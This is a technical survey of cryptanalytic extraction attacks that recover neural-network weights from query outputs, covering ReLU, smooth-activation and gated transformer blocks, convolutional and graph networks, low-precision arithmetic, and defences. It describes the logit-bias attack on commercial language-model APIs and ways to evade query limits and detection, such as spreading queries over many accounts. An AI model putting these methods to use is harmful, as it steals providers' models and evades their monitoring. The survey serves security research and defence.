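No attack can be polynomial for every ReLU network. Extracting the networks that Jagielski and colleagues constructed takes exponentially many queries, even with exact outputs. Labels can't make extraction easier, because the service calculates them from the same outputs. Extraction can therefore be polynomial only for a restricted class of networks.

The restriction on the 2024 attack is how often useful dual points occur. Every neuron has to switch somewhere on a decision boundary, and each neuron that feeds into it has to be active at some of those points. If each of these events has probability at least p, an attacker needs on the order of 1/p dual points, times a logarithmic factor to cover all the events. The attack is polynomial if 1/p grows polynomially with the size of the network, since sorting the points and finding the signs are then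 polynomial too, provided that each vote's advantage over a coin toss does not shrink too quickly. Ito, Miura and Todo accept that this assumption about 1/p is reasonable when neurons switch about equally often, but their experiments suggest that it fails as trained networks become deeper.

The problem is easier if the copy may be wrong on a small fraction δ of inputs. In a network with N hidden neurons, the attacker can then treat a neuron as fixed if its rarer state occurs on less than δ/N of inputs, because all such neurons together affect at most a fraction δ of inputs. Every other neuron takes both states within about N/δ random inputs on average. For the CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons and δ = 1%, that is about 83,000 inputs. Cross-layer extraction can then handle the neurons that seem persistent. This argument makes an approximate polynomial attack plausible but does not prove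 that one exists, because the attacker cannot see the neurons' states and needs the switches to occur on decision boundaries, where they may be much rarer.

Precision imposes a separate condition. Carlini and colleagues note that using k times as many bits reduces rounding errors exponentially, while arithmetic takes only about k² times as much computation. If errors grow by a fixed factor per layer, the number of bits needed grows only in proportion to depth. But the service sets the precision at which the network itself runs, and at a fixed 64 bits the errors will eventually become too large as depth increases.

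The complete attacks give little information about how the number of dual points and queries needed grows with depth. Going from four hidden layers to six raised both by a factor of 20, which fits exponential growth of about 4.5 times per layer and growth with roughly the seventh power of the depth equally well. The researchers also chose the number of dual points in advance and did not report the smallest number that would have worked.

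## Which architectures and number formats do the attacks reach?

The attacks described so far mostly target fully connected ReLU networks that run in 64-bit arithmetic and have layer sizes the attacker knows. Few commercial networks fit that description. Since 2025, researchers have dropped several of these conditions, usually one at a time and on small networks.

### Activations that let negative numbers through

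Several ways of finding a neuron's sign work only because a ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs. A PReLU instead multiplies negative inputs by a learned number s, so the neuron affects the output on both sides of its kink. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* explains that the attacker can then no longer recognise the inactive side by a lack of change. The wiggle test is also weaker, because the target neuron still contributes on the negative side, at s times the strength.

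Kinks still reveal the weights up to a multiplier, and the gradients on either side of a kink reveal both the sign and s. Suppose the neurons in the earlier two-input example are PReLUs, with s = 0.2 for the first. At the kink (0, 1), the gradients on the two sides are (4, −5) and (−0.8, −2.6). Written in terms of the signatures (1, −½) and (1, 1), they are

(4, −5) = 6·(1, −½) − 2·(1, 1)

(−0.8, −2.6) = 1.2·(1, −½) − 2·(1, 1).

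The paper assumes that s lies between 0 and 1, so the side with the larger coefficient is the positive one. The first neuron's coefficient is 6 on that side and 1.2 on the other, which gives s = 1.2/6 = 0.2. The attack fails on networks whose layers widen sharply, and the MNIST network it recovered from a few top probabilities had only ten hidden neurons. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) covers further activations, including leaky ReLU and step functions, with raw outputs and with labels.

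Transformers, the networks behind current language models, mostly use smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU, which have no kinks. SiLU returns z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 9.9995 for z = 10 and −0.0005 for z = −10, so far from zero it behaves almost exactly like a ReLU. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, attack such networks without needing a kink by comparing the nearly linear zones on either side of the curved part and using higher-order derivatives. They report that signatures are easier to recover for several smooth activations than for ReLU, and that an attacker can identify an unknown activation function. However, according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, that attack needs high precision and may recover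 only some of the parameters.

### Curvature in place of kinks

Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, measure curvature directly. Their target is the feed-forward block, a part of every transformer layer that has one hidden layer:

g(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where φ is GELU or SiLU. The second derivatives of an output with respect to all pairs of inputs form a matrix, the Hessian. For a weighted combination of outputs with weights c, it is

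H = Σⱼ (c·vⱼ) φ″(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ,

where wⱼ holds neuron j's incoming weights and vⱼ its outgoing ones. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed matrix wⱼwⱼᵀ. For a ReLU, φ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, so this method finds nothing there.

A different choice of c mixes the same matrices in different proportions, which lets the attacker separate them. Take two neurons with weights (2, −1) and (1, 1). Their matrices, written row by row, are [4, −2; −2, 1] and [1, 1; 1, 1]. Suppose the attacker measures these two mixtures:

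H₁ = [5, −1; −1, 2] and H₂ = [7, 1; 1, 4].

A matrix that comes from a single neuron has determinant zero, so the attacker looks for the values of t that make the determinant of H₂ − tH₁ zero, which are 1 and 3. For t = 1, the matrix is [2, 2; 2, 2], which gives the direction (1, 1). For t = 3, it is [−8, 4; 4, −2], which gives (2, −1). The sign remains unknown, as it does with kinks, because (−2, 1) produces the same matrix as (2, −1).

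The tested blocks have 64 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, too many for this elimination. Hasan and Vassilev instead search numerically for 128 directions that together reproduce 16 measured Hessians. Measuring one Hessian takes 2·64² + 1 = 8,193 queries, and the same queries supply all 16 because each returns all 64 outputs.

The tests used small image-classifying transformers trained on CIFAR-10. The average cosine between recovered and true directions was 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU. A cosine of 0.92 is an angle of about 23 degrees, so these estimates are rough compared with the weights that kink-based attacks recover to six or more digits. With only four Hessians, the search could fit the measurements well without getting any direction's cosine above 0.9, so a good fit doesn't prove that the directions were recovered.

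The researchers then fixed the recovered directions, fitted the block's other parameters to 12,000 further answers, and put the copy back into the original classifier. The classifier gave the same label as before on 92.8% of test images for GELU and 95.0% for SiLU. The rest of the classifier was unchanged, and the researchers did not compare the copy with a block fitted from scratch, so it is unclear how much the recovered directions contributed.

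The attack also assumes unusual access, in which the attacker chooses the vector that enters the block and sees the vector that leaves it. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that an attacker could get this access when a service splits a model between machines or lets customers call its parts separately. Someone who types a prompt or uploads a picture has no such control.

### Rounding a curved function

Their tests with rounded outputs follow the same logic as the error budget for kinks, with one difference. To estimate curvature, the attacker divides a second difference by the square of the step h. If the rounding step is s, the error in a diagonal entry of one output's Hessian is at most

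2s / h²,

so doubling h cuts it to a quarter. A longer step also adds an error of its own, which grows with h², because the curvature changes along the way.

Rounding to four decimals made the attack fail at the step size that had worked on exact outputs. Longer steps restored it.

| Step h | Largest rounding error in a diagonal entry | Average cosine | Directions with cosine of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
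| 0.01 | 2 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 31% |
| 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.91 | 86% |
| 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.92 | 87% |

(The error column applies the formula above with s = 0.0001.)

The attacker can choose h without knowing the true weights by picking the step size whose Hessians are easiest to reproduce, which takes 8,193 queries per step size tried. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 gave a similar result. These figures come from one run on one GELU network, and Hasan and Vassilev did not test coarser rounding. Still, the figures show that a defence tested against a single step size can look much stronger than it is.

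### Gated blocks from language models

Many language models use a more complicated block, in which each hidden unit passes one weighted sum, the gate g, through the SiLU activation and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum u, giving silu(g)·u. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, again use Hessians to find the gate directions, then find the signs by comparing the outputs for x and −x.

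Suppose g = 2 and u = 3 at some input. The unit outputs 5.285 there and 0.715 at the opposite input, where both sums change sign. The average of the two outputs is 3, and half their difference is 2.285. If the gate's weights had the opposite sign, the outputs would be −0.715 and −5.285. Half the difference would still be 2.285, but the average would be −3. The attacker can therefore fit the sizes of the weights to the differences without knowing any signs, and then determine the signs from the averages. This symmetry requires a block without biases, as in the tested models.

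The targets were blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma, three families of language models with public weights. In high-precision arithmetic, the median error on new inputs was below 1% in every test. For six Qwen layers with 1,024 inputs, restricted to 128 of the outputs, it was below 0.001%. In the Llama test, the attack recovered all 8,192 gate directions but used only 256 input coordinates. Shi and Fu describe these as experiments on isolated blocks. Nobody has shown how to obtain a block's inputs and outputs from a complete model's answers.

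### Convolutional networks and their shared kernels

Convolutional networks, a common design for images, replace the separate weights of a fully connected layer with copies of a small grid of weights called the kernel. The network places the kernel over each patch of the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels underneath, plus a bias, so each position acts as one neuron. For example, a 2 × 2 kernel with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1) has four positions on a 3 × 3 image whose pixels are numbered row by row.

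| Kernel position | Weights on pixels 1 to 9 |
|---|---|
| Top left | 1, 2, 0, 3, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Top right | 0, 1, 2, 0, 3, −1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Bottom left | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 0, 3, −1, 0 |
| Bottom right | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 0, 3, −1 |

These rows form an ordinary weight matrix, although most of its entries are zero for a realistic image. Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* to attack convolutional networks with the method for fully connected ones.

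Weight sharing makes extraction easier. At a kink, the change in gradient is a multiple of one row. If the attacker measures (0, −0.5, −1, 0, −1.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), the zeros show that the kernel is at the top right, and the other entries give its weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : −1. Kinks from the other positions give the same ratio, so the attacker can combine points from all four and needs to find the sign and bias only once. A 5 × 5 kernel on a 28 × 28 image has 576 positions but only 25 weights and one bias. If some positions rarely switch, the others can supply the missing points.

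Most convolutional layers use several kernels, each producing its own output channel. The attacker groups the measured rows by ratio, and each group belongs to one kernel.

Many networks then shrink the result by pooling, which combines neighbouring positions. Average pooling is a fixed linear step, so it merges with the next layer's weights. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window, which hides some kinks and creates others. If a neuron switches while another position in its window has a larger value, the switch does not affect the output. When two positions tie for the largest value, the output has a kink even though neither neuron is switching.

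At such a tie, the gradient changes by a multiple of the difference between two rows. For the top two positions above, the difference is

(1, 1, −2, 3, −4, 1, 0, 0, 0).

The attacker can still work out the kernel from this. The first entry is the kernel's first weight, 1. The second entry is the second weight minus the first, so the second weight is 2. The next row of pixels gives the weights 3 and −1 in the same way. Both positions have the same bias, which cancels, so the attacker needs an ordinary ReLU kink to find the bias.

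In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) credit the treatment of these ties to an algebraic attack that Zirui Chen and colleagues presented at CRYPTO 2026. That attack uses raw outputs. For attacks that use labels, Chen and colleagues apply their faster sorting of dual points to max-pooling networks, grouping the points by kernel.

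*End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) attacks networks with average pooling using only their output labels. The copies of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers gave the same label as the original on every input tested. The attacker knew the architecture in advance.

### Graphs and sequences

A graph network classifies linked items, such as papers that cite each other, and each item's label depends on its neighbours as well as the item itself. This mixing hides which input caused a change. In *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) query two items at a time in a fixed order, then find dual points and compare distances on the two sides of each, much as in the 2024 label-only attack. Their largest network had 10,660 parameters,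 and after 48.68 million item queries, the copy matched its labels on all 8,171 items tested. Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, extend extraction to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time using the same weights at each step.

### Finding the architecture during the attack

An attacker who does not know a layer's width can guess it and check the guess against the recovered weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* starts with a width of one and increases it. Suppose the layer has 20 neurons and the attacker assumes 23. The three extra neurons do not exist, so they have no weight in the next layer, and each weight vector recovered for that layer ends in three zeros. These zeros do not appear when the guess is too small.

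A second check uses the 2020 sign test, in which the output should stay the same on exactly one side of a kink. The output changes on both sides if the guessed width is too small. The attacker can recognise the last hidden layer because each of its neurons has the same effect on the output at every critical point. The attack needs raw outputs, and it succeeded end to end on several fully connected networks, including some whose layers widen.

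Convolutional layers have more settings to find, but an attacker can read most of them from the recovered rows. In the 3 × 3 example, the nonzero entries of each row fill a 2 × 2 block of pixels, so the kernel is 2 × 2. Neighbouring blocks start one pixel apart, so the kernel moves one pixel at a time. Blocks cut off at the image's edge would show that the network adds a border of zeros. The number of different ratios gives the number of channels, and rows that equal the difference between the kernel at two positions reveal max pooling. In a fully connected layer, the rows have nonzero entries throughout.

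Liu, Ma and colleagues call their method feedback-agnostic because critical points found from raw outputs and dual points found from labels yield the same rows. The attacker still has to choose a point-finding method to suit the service's output. They tested networks with two convolutional layers followed by one or two fully connected ones, and recovered every setting correctly with both kinds of output. For the smaller design with raw outputs, the whole attack took about 1.5 million queries and 159 seconds. The architecture step took about 214,000 of those queries and 17 of those seconds, so hiding the architecture adds little protection for networks of this size.

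### Arithmetic with 32, 16 and 8 bits

Commercial networks often run in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic to save time and memory. They round after nearly every operation rather than only rounding the final output, so errors in each layer pass into the next. Where the output would be linear under exact arithmetic, it instead changes in irregular steps.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, a November 2026 study of attacks that measure a chip's power consumption, describes how the gaps between 16-bit numbers widen as the numbers grow. Neighbouring values are about 0.001 apart between 1 and 2 but 0.0078 apart between 8 and 16, so adding 0.003 to 8 gives 8 again. A neuron that adds up many products can therefore lose small ones entirely.

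A 16-bit logit between 8 and 16 has the same rounding step as the 8-bit outputs that defeated Noman and colleagues' attack on networks with one hidden layer. An attacker may not be able to compensate by searching more finely for jumps. If the service also converts inputs to 16 bits, there are only 1,024 values between 1 and 2, so the attacker can halve that interval only ten times, while the label-only attacks rely on about forty halvings.

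The power-analysis study also shows that 16-bit arithmetic reveals little about a weight's last digit. On average, about a quarter of inputs gave exactly the same product whether multiplied by the true weight or by a neighbouring 16-bit value. The researchers simulated an attacker who sees a noise-free count of the bits that flip at each step of every sum, which is far more than a prediction service returns. Even with 150,000 such recordings, the attacker did not recover every weight of an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, whereas the same kind of attack on the AES cipher needs fewer than ten.

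But an attacker who only wants a working copy can ignore many of these errors. With 5,000 power recordings, the simulated attack produced a copy of the same network that was about as accurate as the original. VGG-11, a larger image classifier, took 20,000 recordings, and 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by the study's count. As precision falls, exact recovery therefore fails well before useful imitation does. An attacker who sees only the network's outputs has much less information than these power measurements provide.

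Researchers have directly tested extraction at low precision only on single steps of an attack or single blocks of a network. Abad and colleagues also tested signature recovery in 16-bit arithmetic, where combining the outputs helped less than at 32 bits. Shi and Fu ran four of their experiments on blocks in 32-bit or 16-bit formats, or in a graphics-processor format that stores 32 bits but multiplies with fewer. The median error rose to between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no copy matched every stored weight. No published attack has recovered a complete deep network that runs in 16-bit arithmetic.

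There is even less evidence for 8-bit inference. Noman and colleagues tested 8-bit weights but still ran the network in full precision. True 8-bit inference usually also rounds the values passed between layers to 256 levels. Each first-layer neuron then makes the output jump at a series of parallel hyperplanes perpendicular to its weight vector. With precise inputs, an attacker might locate these jumps more easily than a single kink, but nobody seems to have tested this.

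Some private-inference systems use fixed-point numbers, which wrap around to the other end of their range when they grow too large. Zhang and colleagues found that this wraparound leaks information, and they use it in their attack. Lower precision removes the small differences that existing attacks measure, but it also introduces errors that can depend on the weights.

### The gap in scale

The next table lists some of the largest or most realistic targets for which researchers have recovered a whole network or block. Parameter counts exclude biases, except for the graph network.

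| Target | What the attacker saw | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, one hidden layer (Carlini and colleagues) | Raw output | 100,480 parameters | Complete |
| ReLU network, six hidden layers (Ito, Miura and Todo) | Labels | 13,984 parameters | 93 to 95 of 96 hidden neurons |
| Graph network (Li, Zhuang and colleagues) | Labels | Up to 10,660 parameters | Same labels on all items tested |
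| Transformer block (Hasan and Vassilev) | The block's own output | 16,384 parameters | Approximate |
| Gemma block (Shi and Fu) | The block's own output | 1,152 inputs and outputs | Median error below 1% |

The largest version of Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 language model, has 405 billion parameters, about four million times as many as the first network in the table. At that network's rate of 30 queries per parameter, extraction would take 12 trillion queries. The actual number would be far higher, because deeper networks have needed thousands of times more queries per parameter and present other obstacles, such as the persistent neurons described in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*. Customers also can't submit the arbitrary vectors these attacks require, because a language model takes words as input.

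The networks are also poor at their tasks by current standards. The CIFAR-10 classifiers in the earlier experiments get only about half of the test images right. The 16-bit convolutional network gets 84%, but according to the power-analysis study, it is beyond the reach of existing attacks on outputs.

One attack did recover weights from commercial language models. In 2024, a team led by Nicholas Carlini reconstructed the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The last step of a language model multiplies a hidden vector h by a matrix W that has one row for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The logits are therefore

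z = Wh.

If the final hidden vector h has 2,048 entries and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, every list of 50,000 logits is a linear combination of the 2,048 columns of the output matrix W. The attacker collects logits for a few thousand prompts and counts how many of the lists are linearly independent, which gives the size of h. The lists also determine W up to an unknown invertible matrix G, since WG and G⁻¹h produce the same logits as W and h. This attack uses only linear algebra, not kinks, and reveals nothing about the weights of earlier layers, so it can't continue inward as the attacks on ReLU networks do.

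The services returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely words, but they let customers add a bias to any word's logit. By adding a large bias, the attacker could get chosen words into the returned list, then subtract the bias from the result. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of the attack. A provider can block this version of the attack by calculating the reported log-probabilities before adding the customer's bias, so that the bias no longer reveals hidden words.

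## How much protection do coarser outputs give?

In their 2020 paper, Carlini and colleagues listed three promising defences: detecting an attack in progress, adding noise to the computation, and returning only the top label. They wrote that any of these would "easily break" their attack. These defences would still break the program they published, which fails even when the service rounds its scores to 32 bits. But later attacks can recover small trained networks from labels alone, and attacks that use longer steps can recover rough copies of tiny networks from finely rounded scores. The researchers behind these later attacks have tested noise and detection much less.

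### Four output policies compared

The table's figures for exact logits come from the 2020 attack, those for rounded scores from Noman and colleagues, and those for labels from *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. A dash means the study gives no figure.

| | Exact logits | Fine rounding (18 bits or more) | Coarse rounding (16 bits or fewer) | Labels only |
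|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must change | Nothing | Take longer steps and count rounding levels | Locate jumps in the score, or bends in the surfaces where it jumps | Locate bends in the decision boundary |
| Queries | 3 million | 7.7 to 12.2 million | – | 5.3 billion for four hidden layers, 106 billion for six |
| Time | Under an hour | – | – | About an hour for the signatures of six layers; – for the queries |
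| Largest fully connected network recovered | 128 hidden neurons in one layer | 40 hidden neurons in one layer, with output errors of 11% to 35% | 30 hidden neurons in two layers, with errors of 11% to 12% (one preliminary test) | 93 to 95 of 96 hidden neurons in six layers |
| Change in honest users' scores | None | Less than 5 parts per million | 5 parts per million at 16 bits, 0.1% at 8 bits, a few percent at 4 bits | No scores at all |

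The networks differ from column to column, so the query counts show only roughly how much each policy adds to the attacker's work. Attacks on deeper networks take many queries even with exact outputs. The attack on eight hidden layers of eight neurons took about 300 million, compared with 5.3 billion for the label-only attack on four layers of 16. The networks in the rounding columns are small partly because little testing has been done, and nobody has shown that 40 neurons is a limit.

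Rounded scores normally still reveal the top class, so returning them can hardly protect a network better than returning only labels. The label-only column therefore shows roughly the most protection an owner can gain against known attacks by reducing output precision.

### Random noise and averaging

Suppose the service adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every score. An attacker can send the same query n times and average the answers, which reduces the noise to

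σ / √n.

Reducing noise from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ by averaging takes (10⁻³ / 10⁻⁶)² = 10⁶ repeats per point. Reaching 10⁻¹⁶, about the precision of the 64-bit outputs that the original attack used, would take 10²⁶ repeats, which is infeasible.

Averaging needs far fewer repeats when the steps are longer. The second difference used to measure a kink counts the middle output twice, so its noise has standard deviation √(1 + 1 + 4)·σ, or about 2.45σ. The next table gives the number of repeats that reduce this to 1% of the signal when σ = 10⁻³ and the slope changes by 1 at the kink.

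| Step length | Repeats of each query |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 60,000 |
| 0.01 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 6 |

With steps of 0.001, measuring all 784 weights of a first-layer neuron would take about 94 million queries. Steps ten times longer would take a hundredth as many, provided they don't reach another neuron's kink.

Stochastic rounding is a form of random noise. If the service rounds scores to multiples of 0.1, it returns a true score of 2.37 as 2.4 with probability 0.7 and as 2.3 with probability 0.3. The average is exactly 2.37, so repeated queries reveal digits that ordinary rounding would hide. The standard deviation is at most half the rounding step, so with a step of 0.01, reaching a precision of 10⁻⁶ takes up to 25 million repeats. Noman and colleagues discuss this defence without testing it, and conclude that it changes the number of queries the attacker needs but does not make the attack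 impossible.

Stochastic rounding has one advantage over ordinary rounding, which is that it blurs the jumps. An attacker can locate a sharp jump to twelve digits with forty queries, but not if the output near the jump is random.

Noise can hinder a label-only attacker in the same way, if the service adds it before choosing the label. If the logit difference has slope g across the decision boundary, the label is partly random within about σ/g of the boundary, and n queries locate the boundary only to within about σ / (g√n). For σ = 10⁻³ and g = 1, locating it to within 10⁻¹² takes about 10¹⁸ queries instead of forty. Honest users would lose little, because their labels could change only if the top two logits were within a few thousandths of each other.

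By this argument, labels with noise should protect a network far better than labels alone. But the argument depends on the attacker needing twelve digits at every boundary point. An adapted attack might take longer steps and combine many rough measurements, as attacks on rounded scores do.

### Noise that stays the same for each input

A service can stop an attacker from averaging out the noise over repeated queries by computing the noise from the input and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same noise. The attacker can instead query many inputs that differ only in, say, the tenth decimal place. The true score hardly changes, but the noise does, so averaging still works.

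If the owner makes the noise vary slowly, neighbouring inputs get nearly the same amount, and most of it cancels when the attacker subtracts one output from another. Noise is most troublesome when it changes over about the same distance as the attacker's step, but the attacker can change the step length.

Low-precision arithmetic produces errors of this kind because the same input always causes the same rounding errors inside the network. Abad and colleagues counted how often an attempt to cross a single neuron's kink gave a usable measurement.

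| Arithmetic inside the network | Random networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 100% | 99% |
| 32-bit | 98% | 97% |
| 16-bit | 2.4% | 1.1% |

Even the usable measurements were inaccurate at 16 bits. With weight vectors scaled to length 1, the largest error in a neuron's weights and bias was typically 0.13 for random networks and 0.22 for trained ones. Longer steps and a further correction reduced this error to 0.035 for random networks but increased it to 0.30 for trained ones.

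Computing in 16 bits may therefore protect weights better than rounding the final score. But the tests covered only networks with one hidden layer, and none of the methods averaged over neighbouring inputs. An attack designed to handle the errors from 16-bit arithmetic might do better.

### Coarse inputs

The attacks also depend on precise inputs, which a service for ordinary images could block by accepting only 8-bit pixels, whose values are about 0.0039 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. This wouldn't affect honest users, whose images are already in this format.

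Coarse inputs would do little to stop an attacker who sees exact logits. The attacker can measure the slope on each side of a kink and calculate where the two straight pieces meet, without querying the kink itself. The main difficulty is that steps of 0.0039 sometimes cross other kinks. In the earlier counts for small MNIST networks, steps of 0.001 crossed two or more first-layer kinks in at most 3.4% of probes. If that share grows in proportion to the step, it would be at most about 13% for steps of 0.0039, which an attacker could probably handle by discarding bad measurements.

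Coarse inputs matter much more when the attacker sees only labels. With a position error of ε = 0.0039 and a step of t = 0.1 along the boundary, the earlier estimate 2ε/t gives an error of about 8% in the ratio of two weights, compared with two parts in a billion for the high-precision search described earlier. The attacker can't recover the missing digits by searching longer, because there are no inputs between neighbouring pixel values.

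An attacker may be able to get round this by changing several pixels at once. Suppose the logit difference rises by 1 per unit of one pixel and by 0.99 per unit of another. Raising the first pixel by one level and lowering the second by one changes the difference by only 0.01/255, or about 0.00004. With hundreds of pixels, an attacker who roughly knows the slopes could find allowed images extremely close to the boundary, and the labels of those images would narrow down the weights further. It is unclear how many queries this would take.

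The owner also has to limit the precision of the values that reach the network, not only of the pixels a user uploads. If a service shrinks a 12-megapixel photograph to 224 × 224 pixels by averaging, each network input is the mean of about 240 original pixels and can take around 61,000 values instead of 256. The attacker regains much of the lost precision unless the service rounds again after resizing.

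### Query limits

Suppose a service allows each customer 10,000 queries a day.

| Attack | Queries | Time with one account |
|---|---|---|
| Exact logits, one layer of 128 neurons | 3 million | 300 days |
| Scores rounded to 18 bits, one layer of 40 neurons | 12.2 million | 3.3 years |
| Labels, four layers of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion | about 1,450 years |
| Labels, six layers of 16 neurons | 106 billion | about 29,000 years |

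Query limits and coarse outputs therefore reinforce each other. Noman and colleagues recommend combining the two because their attack needs so many queries, although they did not test the combination. Periodically retraining the network should also help, because equations collected from the old weights don't fit the new ones.

An attacker can weaken a query limit by opening more accounts. With 1,000 accounts, the label-only attack on four layers would take about a year and a half. A strict limit also affects honest customers who process large amounts of data, and it does little against imitation, which took only 250 queries for the house-number classifier.

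### Detecting an attack

A model's owner could search the query log for the unusual queries that extraction uses. These queries lie along straight lines, repeatedly halve an interval, or differ in a single coordinate. Many are random vectors that look nothing like photographs.

The owner can also check the network's logits for signs of an attack, even if customers cannot see them. In a binary search for a decision boundary, the top two logits get closer with each query. After twenty halvings of an interval of length 1, they typically differ by about a millionth if the gap between them changes with slope 1 along the interval. Ordinary inputs very rarely come this close to a tie, so thousands of near-ties from one account would be strong evidence of an attack. A label-only attacker can't easily avoid near-ties, because labels far from the boundary give little information about its exact position.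 An attacker with exact logits can stay away from both boundaries and kinks, so this check would reveal less.

Attackers could hide near-ties among ordinary queries or spread them over many accounts. Sending 99 ordinary queries for every suspicious one would raise the total from 5.3 billion queries to 530 billion. The attack papers do not show how well any of this works in practice, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* explicitly leaves query filtering, rate limits and monitoring outside its scope.

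Some deployments rule out these controls. If a company puts its network on customers' own devices in disguised form, the customers can query it without limit or supervision. In secure inference, the owner can count queries but cannot inspect the inputs, because the protocol is designed to hide them.

### Training neurons to resemble each other

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed a defence that leaves the outputs exact. They train the network with an additional penalty:

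loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The sum runs over pairs of neurons in the same layer, wᵢ and wⱼ are their weight vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to make neurons similar enough to switch on and off together. The change of gradient at a kink would then mix the contributions of several neurons, and the attacker could not separate them. Kurian and Aysu argue that protecting the first layer is enough, because the attacker needs its weights to recover the weights of later layers.

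The defence had little effect on honest users. Accuracy on seven MNIST networks changed by between −0.92 and +0.83 percentage points, and the defence adds no computation when the network answers a query, though the owner has to retrain the network. Kurian and Aysu report that existing attacks extracted unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours but did not extract protected ones within 48 hours.

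The times reported for unprotected networks may not be for complete extractions. One of the networks has eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, an architecture on which Foerster and colleagues' attack had stalled in the fourth layer. Kurian and Aysu list this network as having 12,560 parameters, which is the number of weights and biases in its first layer alone.

There are also problems with the reasoning behind the defence. Kurian and Aysu's worked example has two neurons with the same weights (a₁, a₂) and outgoing weights c₁ and c₂. They write that the attacker gets a wrong signature because the two contributions mix. But the measured ratio is

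(c₁a₂ + c₂a₂) / (c₁a₁ + c₂a₁) = a₂ / a₁,

which is correct unless c₁ + c₂ = 0. The attacker doesn't need to separate the neurons either, since one neuron with outgoing weight c₁ + c₂ computes the same function.

They also calculate the probability that the attack succeeds. For the network with eight hidden layers, the defence lowers it from 0.74 to 0.0017. This calculation is based on the share of inputs at which one neuron of a pair is active and the other is not. But an attacker can search for a kink and then take very small steps around it, rather than rely on random inputs. The formula also leaves out biases. The neurons max(0, x₁ + 2x₂) and max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) have identical weights, but they become active at parallel lines about 1.3 apart, so a small step can't cross both.

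Kurian and Aysu concede that the defence does not improve theoretical security. In their view, it makes finding suitable critical points harder in practice.

### How an adapted attack broke the defence

In November 2026, *Breaking TraintoDefend* showed that the existing attack was instead failing because its program sorted good measurements wrongly. Neurons in the protected networks rarely switched together when the attacker took small steps.

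The original program assigns two measured rows to the same neuron if enough of their weights agree after rescaling. For 784 inputs, it requires only ten matching weights, however different the other 774 are. This rule made no mistakes in ordinary networks, but in protected ones, whose weights are similar by design, it produced 83 false links between neurons in a network with layers of 8 neurons and 50,074 in one with layers of 64. One false link is enough to merge two groups, and the errors involved every first-layer neuron in the four networks examined.

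The new attack changes only the sorting rule. It finds the single scale factor that best fits all the weights the two rows have in common, then checks how much the rows still differ. Take the rows (2, 4, 6) and (1, 2, 3.5). Their first two weights match with a factor of 2, so a rule that counts matches might accept them. The best factor for all three weights is about 1.8, which leaves a difference of 7% of the first row's length, far too much for precise measurements of the same neuron. The attack also applies this factor to the biases, which separates neurons with parallel hyperplanes.

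With this rule, the attack recovered 100% of first-layer signatures in all six protected networks, up from 0%. The largest relative error was about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the attack needed only about 27 to 200 critical points per network.

The researchers stopped the attack before producing a complete copy. Similar weights also make the voting methods for finding signs less reliable, so the defence might still hinder sign recovery. But these networks have 784 inputs and at most 64 first-layer neurons, so an attacker can normally find the first layer's signs by solving a system of equations instead of voting.

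### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

The 48-hour test showed only that an existing program failed; the outputs may still have revealed the weights. Rounding to 32 bits at first looked equally strong because it defeated the original attack in all nine tests, but an attack that Noman and colleagues designed for rounded scores succeeded at the same setting on all eight networks they tried.

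A useful test therefore assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, including the rounding step, the distribution of the noise or the training penalty. Cryptographers routinely assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key. When an attack fails, the tester should find out which stage failed and whether the information that stage needed is still in the outputs. If it is, a small change to the attack's code may restore the attack.

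### What owners gain and users lose

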